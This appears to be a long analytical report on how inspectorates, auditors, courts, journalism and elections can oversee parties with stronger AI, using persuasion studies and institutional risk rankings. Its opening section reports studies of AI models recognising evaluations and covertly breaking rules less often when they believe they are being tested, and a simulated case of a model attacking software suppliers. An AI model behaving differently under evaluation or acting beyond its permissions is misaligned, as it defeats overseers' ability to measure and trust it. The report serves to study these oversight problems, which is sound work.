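Even if evaluators keep their questions secret from the company, the model still receives them during the test. AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently, much as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. A model can learn to do this in training without anyone deliberately programming it.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human volunteers scored 0.92. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the results show that models can recognise tests, but not how often they do so unprompted.

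The effect on behaviour matters more to an inspector. Later in 2025, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's models in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Special training cut the rate for the o3 model from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the researchers also found that the models broke rules less often when they believed they were being evaluated, so some of the improvement may have come from better recognition of tests.

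A small calculation shows how badly this can distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks of a certain kind, recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well when it does. The rate in tests will be

5% × (1 − 0.8) = 1%

In 300 test runs, an inspector would expect to see 3 violations instead of 15. If the model recognised 99% of tests, the violation rate in testing would fall to 0.05%, and the inspector would have an 86% chance of seeing no violations. Running more of the same tests would then help very little. The inspector needs tests that the model does not recognise, or evidence from real use.

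Bad results are usually more informative than good ones. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. This is a reason for concern even if the model recognised some of the simulations. But the result does not establish a rate for real use, which could be higher or lower. A model that suspects a scenario is fake might behave better because it expects inspection, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

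Observing models in use is the equivalent of driving the Jetta on the road. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the AI Office's requests covered how developers monitor the use of their models. That lets the Office compare test results with behaviour outside tests, if it sees the monitoring records themselves and not just the developers' summaries.

### Supervisors with their own agents

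Financial supervisors are ahead of most inspectorates in using AI, although the Cambridge survey found them behind the firms they oversee. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is a good example because it faces a clear risk of overload. It regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms and will take over the anti-money-laundering supervision of some 60,000 more businesses and sole practitioners. EconoTimes' *FCA Official Says Hundreds Applied for Senior AI Roles as Oversight* (2026) reports that these will move in phases from autumn 2028, although PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) describes the change as happening overnight.

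If the authority gave every firm equal attention and its staff did not grow, the time it could spend on each would eventually fall by more than 60%. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in June that it was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in wholesale markets, where it receives a billion rows of data a day. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) reports that in October he suggested agents could also review cases and look for gaps in intelligence, while people would still make the difficult judgments.

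Agents suit market surveillance because the evidence is close to a physical measurement. The other party to a trade also has a record of it, so a trader cannot easily rewrite what happened. The difficulty is the volume of data. Even if software flagged only one row in a million, the authority would get 1,000 alerts a day, and reviewing them at two hours each would take about 250 people. An agent that dismissed 95% of the alerts would leave a manageable 50. But a trader who learned what the agent dismisses could hide among the 950 alerts that nobody at the authority had read.

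Other supervisors use AI in similar ways. France's market regulator, the AMF (2026), now uses it to help detect fraud, monitor markets and analyse regulatory documents. South Korea's financial supervisor has launched an AI platform to investigate manipulation of cryptocurrency markets (Regulation Asia, *AI Risk & Governance*). *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) describes agencies using AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications.

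These tools mostly help supervisors search through facts and are less help in judging a bank's own AI. S&P Global cites a December 2025 study of 148 supervisors in which 54% said they lacked the capability to assess or oversee AI-based tools and models.

That weakness could become more important if supervisors rely less on detailed rules. In the June speech, Rathi said that traditional rule-making "simply won't work anymore" in some areas, and that the authority would work more collaboratively with firms instead (PYMNTS, *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law*, 2026). This may be sensible when technology changes every few months. But deciding whether a bank has managed a new risk responsibly means judging its explanation, whereas anybody can check whether it has kept a record for five years.

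### How an inspectorate could notice its own failure

As the dispute over American audit inspections showed, a fall in the number of violations found is a poor sign of success, because firms may have improved or inspectors may have got worse at detecting them. To tell the difference, an inspectorate has to measure its own detection rate.

One way is to send two teams to the same sites without telling either what the other found. Suppose the first team reports 30 violations and the second 24, with 18 on both lists. The first team caught 18 of the second team's 24, so its detection rate is about 75%, and the total number of violations is probably about

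30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the teams found 36, so they probably missed about four. This estimate assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. If both teams use the same AI model and it misses twenty further violations, the estimate will still be four. The second team should therefore use a different model, or none.

Planted errors can reveal such shared blind spots. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a detection rate of about 4%. Airports also insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans during ordinary work to test screeners without warning. The FCA could similarly add invented cases of market abuse to the data its agents read, and have people reopen a random sample of the alerts the agents dismissed. The planted cases need to be as hard to detect as a real offender's, or the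 measured detection rate will be too high.

Accidents after a clean report are harder to dispute, but they come late and are rare. If 200 chemical plants have all passed inspection and each has a 1 in 500 chance of a serious accident in a year, an inspectorate would expect two accidents over five years. If its inspections stopped working and the risk doubled, the expected number would rise to four, but four could easily happen by chance even if the risk hadn't changed. The inspectorate would learn more from smaller events such as leaks and near misses, especially if plants that had passed were having them as often as uninspected plants.

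An inspectorate can also record who first discovered each serious violation. If universities, newspapers or former employees are increasingly the first to find them, its own inspections are probably missing violations, as American car inspections were before the West Virginia team drove its three cars. The AI Office opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers when its enforcement powers began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For each report that proves correct, the Office could check whether it had already examined the model and what it had concluded.

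## Elections: how voters judge governments they cannot match

Electorates have never had rough parity with the governments they judge. An inspector who doubts a reading can measure again, but voters get one decision every few years, with no staff and no power to demand documents. They also have little reason to study, because a single vote almost never decides an election. A voter would need months to test a national budget properly, and her vote would still count the same as that of a neighbour who had never opened it.

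Elections rely on methods of judging a government that take much less analysis than evaluating its policies directly. Voters can look at its results, take cues from people whose interests they know, and listen to rival politicians, who have the staff and the motive to expose each other. Whether elections can cope with a large gap in AI between governments and voters depends mostly on how well these methods continue to work.

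### Rewarding results

In 1986, the political scientist John Ferejohn published a model in which voters judge governments only by results. According to Wikisum's summary, *Ferejohn*, voters cannot trust anyone's campaign promises, so they ignore the challenger and treat the election as a referendum on the incumbent. They set a performance standard in advance and re-elect a government that meets it. The government knows whether times are good or bad when it decides how hard to work, but voters can observe only the results.

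In a simplified example with invented numbers, the benefit to voters equals the government's effort multiplied by its luck. Luck is 1 in bad times, 2 in ordinary times and 4 in good times, all equally likely, and the government will make at most three units of effort to stay in office. If voters demand a benefit of 6, the government makes three units of effort in ordinary times and one and a half in good times. In bad times it would need six, so it makes none. Voters get 6, 6 and 0, an average of 4, and no other fixed demand would give them more.

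If voters could see the conditions the government had faced, they could insist on three units of effort every time. They would then get 3, 6 and 12, an average of 7. Voters do not have to understand any policy in either case, but they lose almost half of what they could have had because they do not know the conditions. *Ferejohn (1986)* (2011), a set of notes on the model, infers that voters would pay a journalist to report on conditions and the politician would pay to keep the journalist quiet.

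A government that has been lazy in good times wants voters to believe that times were bad. A good AI model could quickly search thousands of economic statistics and find several that support this story. Voters can see how they have fared without help, but they need some analytic capacity, their own or somebody else's, to judge how much of it was luck.

Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, correct a flaw in Ferejohn's solution. Voters do better if their standard becomes more lenient over time, because this gets more effort out of the politician early on. Millions of people seem unlikely to agree on such a schedule. Ferejohn also concluded that voters should judge a government by an overall measure such as national income, because a government can play voters off against one another if each looks only at her own income. But voters cannot observe national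 income directly, so those who follow this advice depend on official statistics.

### Droughts, floods and sharks

Governments in Ferejohn's model sometimes lose office through bad luck, because voters cannot tell it from laziness. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels made the more worrying claim that voters punish governments even for events that are obviously acts of God, such as droughts, floods and shark attacks (*Blind Retrospection Electoral Responses To Drought, Flu, and Shark Attacks*, 2012).

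In the summer of 1916, a few months before President Woodrow Wilson stood for re-election, sharks killed several swimmers off New Jersey. Achen and Bartels compared Wilson's results with those of the previous election and estimated that the attacks reduced his vote share by more than three percentage points in the affected counties, according to Salon (2022). Bunk reports that they estimated a loss of about ten points in the beach communities.

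Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, collected data on every fatal shark attack in American history and county results from every presidential election between 1872 and 2012, and found no systematic effect. They also argued that Achen and Bartels had treated neighbouring coastal counties as independent evidence, although the same political events affect all of them. Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?* explains that, once this is corrected, an effect as large as the one in New Jersey would occur by chance about 32% of the time, compared with the 1% that Achen and Bartels had reported.

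Achen (2018), replying with Bartels, called this a "profound misreading". Their claim was that voters punish a government when somebody can find a way to hold it responsible for the event, or at least for the response to it, not that shark attacks influence elections in general. That condition explains why most attacks might have no effect, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because one can always say afterwards that no convincing story was available.

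The shark attacks are therefore weak evidence about voters, but the evidence from droughts and floods does not depend on them. If Achen and Bartels are right about the stories, AI could make voters' judgments of results worse. With a strong model, an opposition could plausibly blame the government for almost any misfortune, and a government could excuse almost any failure just as plausibly.

### Selecting better politicians

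Fearon (2012) argues in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* that voters use elections largely to select good politicians, not just to punish poor performance. Many voters like term limits, for example. That would be strange if they thought only the fear of losing kept politicians honest, since a governor in the last term the law allows has no election left to lose. Selection also weakens the threat of removal in Ferejohn's model. A voter who thinks the challenger is slightly better will choose him even if the incumbent has met the target, so the incumbent has less reason to try to meet it.

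Voters trying to select good candidates need evidence of competence and honesty. Past results provide some, and so does anything a good candidate can do that a bad one cannot. Answering a hundred detailed questions about farming or pensions used to show that a candidate had studied the subject.

Campaigns can now use chatbots to answer voters' questions. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used them to text voters in 2026, despite being "personally pretty against AI". Campaigns load these bots with approved material, and a bot can hold thousands of conversations in a day. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that voters may also receive false information or promises that the campaign does not endorse. Because a bot would answer just as fluently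 for a candidate who knew nothing, a live debate is better evidence of what a candidate knows, as long as nobody is supplying the answers.

### Borrowing somebody else's judgment

In 1988, Californians voted on five complicated proposals to reform car insurance. Insurers backed some, and trial lawyers and consumer campaigners backed others. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters about how much they knew and how they had voted. Voters who knew little about the proposals but knew where the insurance industry stood voted much like well-informed voters. A driver who believed that insurers wanted higher premiums could oppose whatever they supported.

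Well-informed voters may also have misjudged what the proposals would do, so voting like them does not guarantee voting correctly. Lupia's result is still encouraging for anyone worried that voters will have weaker AI than the groups trying to persuade them. An insurer with a far better AI model than the driver could produce any number of arguments for its proposal, and she could ignore them all as long as she knew the insurer was behind it.

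The cue stops working if she is wrong about that. An insurer could set up a group that looks like a drivers' association, and AI makes such fronts cheaper to staff. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to create seven imaginary journalists. They also used it to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets before OpenAI stopped them, so readers who trusted those outlets were relying on the judgment of people who did not exist.

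Voters can also ask a chatbot, although few seem to do so. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used one for information about the 2026 elections. Most people who ask chatbots about politics want facts, such as the date of an election, and relatively few ask whom to vote for. When the Princeton researcher Kevin Greene tested answers about when, where and how to vote, accuracy was mostly about 92% to 95%, and it was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Such answers are useful, but an error can still make someone lose their vote.

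Chatbots are much less dependable for checking whether media is real. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

In October, a fake video linked to Russia accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's falsehoods. A voter who used one of these tools to check the video could have become more convinced that it was true.

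### How far a conversation with AI can move opinion

Voters, like a judge hearing two lawyers, need rival politicians to be about equally good at making their case. Two large studies published in December 2025 measured how well AI can make a political case.

About two months before the 2024 election, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in a study published in *Nature*. The 2,306 American participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025). They rated the candidates on a 100-point scale and exchanged three rounds of messages with a bot. Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) reports that the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. The larger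 shift was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

The bots moved opponents by about ten points in Canada and Poland, where 1,530 and 2,118 people took part before the 2025 elections. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told 404 Media for *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* that Americans already knew their candidates very well, and that people respond less to new evidence when they've already heard a lot. That suggests AI may matter most in elections that get little attention, where voters have few other sources. A test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced double-digit shifts.

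*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that roughly a third of the effect in the United States remained after a month. Facts and evidence worked better than emotional appeals, and bots were far less persuasive when the researchers prevented them from using facts. Bots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

In the much larger *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. In a follow-up a month after conversations with one of these two models, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

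Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear gain from tailoring, though in their American experiments conversation was not clearly more persuasive than a generic message either.

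Hackenburg and colleagues also found that persuasive models tended to be less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to rely on facts and 78% otherwise. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. In those conditions, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. Instructing one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods were probably a by-product, seemingly because models pressed for more facts eventually run out of true ones.

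A nine-minute conversation can overload a single voter, who would need about three-quarters of an hour to check those 22 claims at two minutes each.

Persuasion does not require the best model. Hackenburg and colleagues paired a small model that anyone can download with another trained to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger version of GPT-4o. But the training used 56,283 earlier conversations in which the researchers had recorded how people's opinions changed. An access gap between two parties may therefore come less from their models than from their records of what has persuaded voters.

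Later experiments used newer models and compared them with real campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. AI conversations raised support by 20.3 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges, compared with 13.5 points for a video advertisement. The video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, so some of the chatbots' advantage may have come from having more time. Instructions to use facts made some models more persuasive but GPT-4.1 considerably less so, so that part of Hackenburg and colleagues' result may not hold for every model.

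### From an experiment to an election

Suppose that one party's AI conversations reach 10% of voters and move 3 in every 100 of them from the rival party. Its share of the vote rises by

0.10 × 0.03 = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points

The rival loses the same amount, so the margin between them changes by 0.6 points. If 5 million people vote, 15,000 of them switch and the margin changes by 30,000 votes. That would reverse a result of 50.2% to 49.8%, but it would not change the winner of most elections.

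Three in 100 voters reached is somewhat high for the United States. In Lin and colleagues' study, one in 35 people who had not planned to vote for Trump said they would after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot, and one in 21 switched to Harris after talking to a pro-Harris one, according to Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*. If half the voters a campaign reaches already support its candidate, these rates fall to about 1.4 and 2.4 in 100. In Canada and Poland, about one in ten respondents said their voting intention had changed, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, so 3 in 100 may be too low there.

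If both parties have the tool and use it equally well, the shifts cancel out. If one moves 3 voters in 100 and the other moves 2, the stronger party gains 0.1 points in share and 0.2 in margin. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that leading models differ fairly little. Of the models they tested against the advertisement, Claude Sonnet 4 moved opinion on immigration the most, by 22.4 points, and Grok 4 the least, by 18.8. A party with any leading model would therefore be much closer in persuasive power to its best-equipped rival than to a party with none.

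Voters may still judge badly even when the shifts cancel out. Few people will have long conversations with both parties' bots, so most who talk to one will hear only one side. One-sided advice did not help the people in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

Effects are likely to be smaller in a real campaign. The experimenters paid people to take part, whereas a voter can delete a text message without reading it. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this the most important limit on AI persuasion, and Rand also says it is hard to get people to engage. Real voters also hear competing messages, as Vargiu and Nai note, and may talk to a bot weeks before they vote. If only a third of the shift in the example lasted until election day, the margin would change by 0.2 points. Many of the measured effects were also changes in ratings, and the American bots seldom changed how people planned to vote, according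 to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

Some differences work the other way. A campaign can contact the same person repeatedly for months, and may not admit that an AI is writing. It can also concentrate on undecided voters.

Campaigns adopted AI quickly in the 2026 midterms, but there is much less evidence on whether it changed votes. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project considers this figure almost certainly too low. Spending on advertisements does not measure how many people they persuaded, and an AI-made advertisement, unlike a chatbot, cannot answer a viewer's objections.

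Team Mirai, a Japanese party that grew out of an experiment in digital democracy, won 11 seats in the lower house in 2026, with about 3.8 million votes. *Synthetic political actors* traces the party back to "AI Anno", a 2024 campaign for governor of Tokyo that received about 155,000 votes. Other AI-centred candidates did far worse, including one in Britain who received 179 votes, so putting AI at the centre of a campaign does not guarantee support. These results cannot show how much of the support was for the technology and how much was for the people and policies.

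### Changing the results that voters see

A campaign bot changes what voters think of a government's record. A government can also change the record itself, or the figures that describe it, which affects even people who never talk to a bot.

From 2007, Argentina's government published inflation figures of around 10% a year, while independent estimates were often about twice as high. Shoppers could see that prices were rising faster than the government admitted, and economists could collect prices from supermarket websites. Voters cannot check the length of hospital queues or the quality of a river as easily.

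Suppose that a health ministry has 500,000 people on a waiting list. It writes to all of them and removes the 50,000 who do not reply within two weeks. The list shrinks by 10% without any extra operations, and every published number is accurate. Officials have always been able to do this, but with strong AI they could test thousands of definitions, deadlines and reporting dates and choose the combination that looks best in the month before an election.

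If news of the shorter list reaches 60% of voters and persuades 1 in 100 of them to switch to the government, the government's vote share rises by 0.6 points. That is twice the bot's effect, although the news is only a third as persuasive. Many of these voters would also be rewarding the government for a good result, as voters do in Ferejohn's model.

Voters may use opinion polls to judge whether a government has public support, but polls are also vulnerable to manipulation. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that answers online surveys. According to 404 Media, it got past the checks for automated answers in 99.8% of 6,000 attempts. Anyone running enough of these agents could make an unpopular policy look popular in an online poll.

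An opposition party with an excellent model can answer each of a bot's arguments. It would have much more trouble with the waiting list, because its model would have only the published total. To show that nobody had treated the missing 50,000 patients, the party would need the hospitals' records, and it would probably have to rely on an auditor, court, inspector or reporter to get them.

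## Which institutions are likely to fail first

Courts will probably be the first of the five institutions to struggle visibly, because people can now file more than judges have time to read. Auditors who test estimates and inspectors who read companies' own analyses may start to fail just as early, but few people would notice. Elections will probably keep working longer, though their failure would do the most damage.

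This ranking is based on judgment rather than measurement. It combines three different rankings of how vulnerable institutions are to overload, to detection failure and to one-sided advocacy.

### Overload

In 2023, the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped accepting submissions because AI had generated so many of them. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) gives this as one example of a system that relied on the difficulty of writing to limit submissions. Courts generally can't stop accepting claims in the same way, because they have to take any claim that meets their formal rules.

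Australia has seen a surge similar to the one in US federal courts. In February 2026, Justice Adam Hatcher, president of the Fair Work Commission, the country's workplace tribunal, expected its workload to be over 70% higher by the end of the financial year than three years before. According to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, he said "the only reasonable inference" was that AI was the main cause. He had noticed AI-generated language throughout the applications, which shows that people were using AI, though they might have applied without it. The Commission's *AI and increased workload at the Commission* (2026) reports that he also discussed changes to the law that might help.

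American state courts are receiving more AI-written text too, though the amount is hard to measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. But one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings, which supports Georgetown Law's doubts about using such tools on legal text. The Stanford researchers reached their estimate by calibrating detectors on filings with invented citations, which almost certainly involved AI.

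More filings do not necessarily mean overload. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI writing ended at earlier stages, so each may take less of a judge's time. Courts can also defend themselves. *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Florida appeals court banned a disbarred lawyer from representing himself in further filings in his case, after he allegedly "flooded" a trial court. The Australian tribunal now makes parties disclose their use of AI and verify what it produces. These rules took effect on 20 October, eight months after Hatcher's speech, according to *Mopping up AI Slop* (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026). They should discourage careless filings, but the tribunal will still have to read careful ones.

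Regulators that must process applications probably rank next after courts, followed by newsrooms and voters, who can ignore much of what they receive. Auditors are the least exposed because they choose their clients and charge for their time. Courts would no longer rank first if filings kept rising while judges decided cases as quickly as before and appeal courts did not overturn more of their decisions. If filings fall after federal agencies resume enforcing consumer and civil rights law, AI was probably a smaller cause of the increase than it now seems.

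### Detection failure

Audits of estimates will probably fail first. Accounting Today's *Problems found in 40 percent of audits worldwide* describes a 2017 survey of 918 audits of listed companies, in which estimates were one of the two weakest areas. In most of the findings on estimates, auditors had not properly assessed whether managers' assumptions were reasonable. The 2025 survey by IFIAR, the international forum of audit regulators, reports that findings have generally declined since 2014, but that more audits have had at least one since 2022. No evidence links this rise to AI, and inspectors may simply have become stricter.

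Inspectors who review a firm's own analysis are about as likely to fail early as these auditors, as Volkswagen's technical explanations to regulators showed. Inspectors who review an AI developer's safety case may be even more likely to fail. Judges and reporters are likely to fail later, because an opposing party or a witness can often point out what they have missed. Voters are less vulnerable still, because they mostly judge results and so depend less on following an argument. The safest tasks are confirming a bank balance and measuring exhaust.

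A team could test this order by using the best available AI to hide errors in both cash balances and estimates. If auditors caught the same share of each, estimates would not belong near the top. An inspectorate could run the same test with errors hidden in documents and in measurements.

### One-sided advocacy

Courts are likely to fail first, because their method depends on two parties being able to test each other's case. Newsrooms are likely to be next, since a small newspaper may face a much richer subject's lawyers before publication. Rival political parties can usually buy similar AI models, which gives voters some protection. In an audit or inspection, nobody else argues against the company, so the overseer has to think of the objections itself, and if it can't, it will fail to detect problems.

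The evidence for putting courts first is thin, because Suttle and Lillis tested AI judges, not human ones. If human judges reached the same decisions whichever model had helped write the briefs, courts would rank below newsrooms.

### Combining the routes

The table scores each institution from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on five criteria. Audits and inspections each have two rows because their safest and riskiest tasks differ so much.

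| Task | Relies on judging reasoning | Exposure to overload | Slow to adapt | Little power to demand evidence | Failure stays hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of documents | 3: must follow the firm's analysis | 2: must process what firms submit | 3: rigid pay, slow purchasing | 1: strong legal powers | 3: accidents are rare and late | 12 |
| Audits of estimates | 3: assumptions decide the value | 1: auditors choose clients | 2: ample money, slow standards | 2: the client can replace the auditor | 3: the asset may never be sold | 11 |
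| Journalism | 2: witnesses can replace analysis | 2: can ignore tips but not lawsuits | 1: editors can change methods at once | 3: reporters can only ask | 3: nobody sees a missing story | 11 |
| Elections | 1: voters use results and cues | 2: voters can ignore messages but rarely check them | 3: votes are years apart | 3: voters cannot demand documents | 2: prices are obvious, hospital queues less so | 11 |
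| Courts | 2: the opponent tests the case | 3: cannot refuse most claims | 2: new rules take months, new judges years | 1: can compel documents and testimony | 2: backlogs show, wrong judgments may not | 10 |
| Audits of cash | 1: the bank confirms the balance | 1: auditors choose clients | 2: as for estimates | 2: as for estimates | 2: missing cash tends to surface | 8 |
| Inspection by measurement | 1: the instrument gives the answer | 1: inspectors choose what to measure | 3: as for documents | 1: can enter and take samples | 2: a later test can expose a miss | 8 |

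Only two points separate the top five rows, so changing one or two scores can reorder them. Changing the weights can too. Document inspection stays first if any one criterion counts double, unless that criterion is the power to demand evidence, in which case journalism and elections overtake it by 14 points to 13. Courts range from joint second, when overload counts double, to fifth. The bottom two tasks stay there whichever criterion is doubled.

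The totals are also a poor guide to which institutions will fail first. Reliance on reasoning and exposure to overload largely determine how soon a gap in AI starts to do harm, while the other criteria affect how well an institution recovers and how long it takes anyone to notice. The combined score for reasoning and overload is therefore a better guide, and on it courts and document inspection score 5, audits of estimates and journalism 4, elections 3, and the two safest tasks 2. The high total for elections is a reason to expect a failure there to be hard to reverse.

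Journalism would belong lower in the table if insiders kept coming forward as often as before, even at companies with good tools for tracing leaks. Cash audits and physical measurement would belong higher if companies began to routinely fake bank replies or fool portable instruments.

### Why elections may fail late

The history of democratic decline gives some support for placing elections late. *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025) examines 63 episodes between 1900 and 2022. Checks by state institutions generally weakened first, then those by the media and civil society, and finally elections. The sequence was very similar whether or not democracy survived. But the study measured political decline, not gaps in AI, and a ruler may leave elections until last simply because rigging them is conspicuous.

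Elections could also lose their importance without visibly failing. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought described to Zershaaneh Qureshi a scenario in which people still vote, but biased AI systems run by large technology companies help parties choose candidates who suit those companies. The candidates compete over handouts to a population without jobs, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. The scenario depends on AI replacing almost all human work. Hadshar said she would expect only moderate concentration of power if AI stopped improving.

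Voters who misjudge an elected government may lose their means of repairing the other institutions, because that government appoints regulators, funds courts and can change the laws that protect reporters. A bad audit, by contrast, mainly hurts one company's investors and lenders. Elections would belong earlier in the order of likely failure if AI campaigns moved real votes as much as they moved opinions in the experiments, or if voters began to misjudge things they can normally see for themselves, such as prices.

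### How one failure spreads

Suppose a water company understates what it will cost to replace its old pipes, and its auditor accepts the estimate. The regulator then uses the audited accounts to decide that the company can afford the work. A reporter suspects otherwise, but needs an employee who will talk and a court that will quickly dismiss any baseless lawsuit the company files to block the story. If the employee stays silent or the court has a two-year backlog, the story isn't published. At the next election, voters see low water bills and hear the government say the pipes are well managed.

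If the auditor, regulator, reporter and opposition party each had an independent 40% chance of catching the problem, the chance that all four would miss it would be

0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13, or 13%

If the other three institutions relied entirely on the auditor's figure, the chance would be 60%, and all four would provide no more protection than one.

Because these institutions depend on one another, some matter more than their place in the ranking suggests. Voters need reporters, and regulators seem to as well, since companies broke more rules after local newspapers closed. Protecting journalism could therefore prevent failures in other institutions. A well-placed outsider can also stop one institution's failure from spreading to others, as the Financial Times did when it investigated Wirecard despite years of clean audits.

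Rost argues that a wide enough gap in ability would make checks fail together, even if they did not pass information to one another, because each requires the overseer to judge performance for itself. Without such a gap, weakness in one part of accountability need not spread to the others. If a central bank explains itself badly, for example, legislators can still question or replace its head. Rost cites the financial crisis of 2007–2008 as an example of correlated failure, in which fragmented supervision, low capital requirements and the lack of system-wide oversight made one another worse. That crisis shows that institutions can fail together, but it did not require a radical gap in ability.

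Rost's argument concerns a single superintelligent authority and applies less strictly to five separate institutions. An inspector using a probe and a voter looking at a grocery bill do not depend on the same analytic ability. The argument applies better to auditors, judges and inspectors who must all evaluate a company's reasoning, especially if they use the same AI model and share its blind spots.

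### Rost's comparison of six arrangements

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, looked for signs of this strain in existing institutions by rating six arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six requirements. The requirements were accountability, legitimacy (the people affected could accept the reasons given), corrigibility (outsiders can correct or stop the system), non-domination (people can contest decisions), subsidiarity (the right level of government decides) and resilience (the arrangement can survive the failure of a part). He ordered the arrangements by how far the AI exceeds its overseers, except for nuclear inspection, which he included because people often propose it as a model for AI.

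| Arrangement | Strained | Failing |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Legitimacy, accountability, non-domination | None |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Resilience | None |
| EU AI Act | Legitimacy, accountability, non-domination | None |
| International nuclear inspection | Corrigibility, non-domination | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Legitimacy, non-domination, resilience | Corrigibility |
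| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Corrigibility, subsidiarity | Legitimacy, accountability, non-domination, resilience |

Excluding nuclear inspection, the numbers of strained or failing ratings are 3, 1, 3, 4 and 6. Rost suggests that legitimacy and non-domination suffer most as the gap widens because they require people to understand what the system is doing. Corrigibility depends more on legal power, since a regulator can order a company to switch off a system without understanding it, though the regulator still needs some understanding to know when to do so.

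The pattern is weak evidence, as Rost stresses. He was the only rater, and he considers three of the 36 ratings borderline. The most capable AI is also overseen by the weakest institutions, so the voluntary commitments may fail because they are voluntary. Without those commitments, the counts are 3, 1, 3 and 4, and Rost says that four cases would not support even a hypothesis. Ordering the arrangements by the maturity of their institutions would fit about as well. The sentencing software also fits his theory poorly, because legitimacy and non-domination are already strained there although the software is simple. Some ratings are also out of date, since he assessed the EU's law before its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August.

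More usefully, Rost argues that disclosure stops working when the overseen party adapts to it, however capable that party is. Rost predicts that a powerful climate model would remain easy to govern through disclosure, while a less capable system that responds strategically would not. This supports ranking document inspection as riskier than measurement, because a company can rewrite its analysis to suit the inspector much more easily than it can change its chimney emissions.

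### Employees who can refuse

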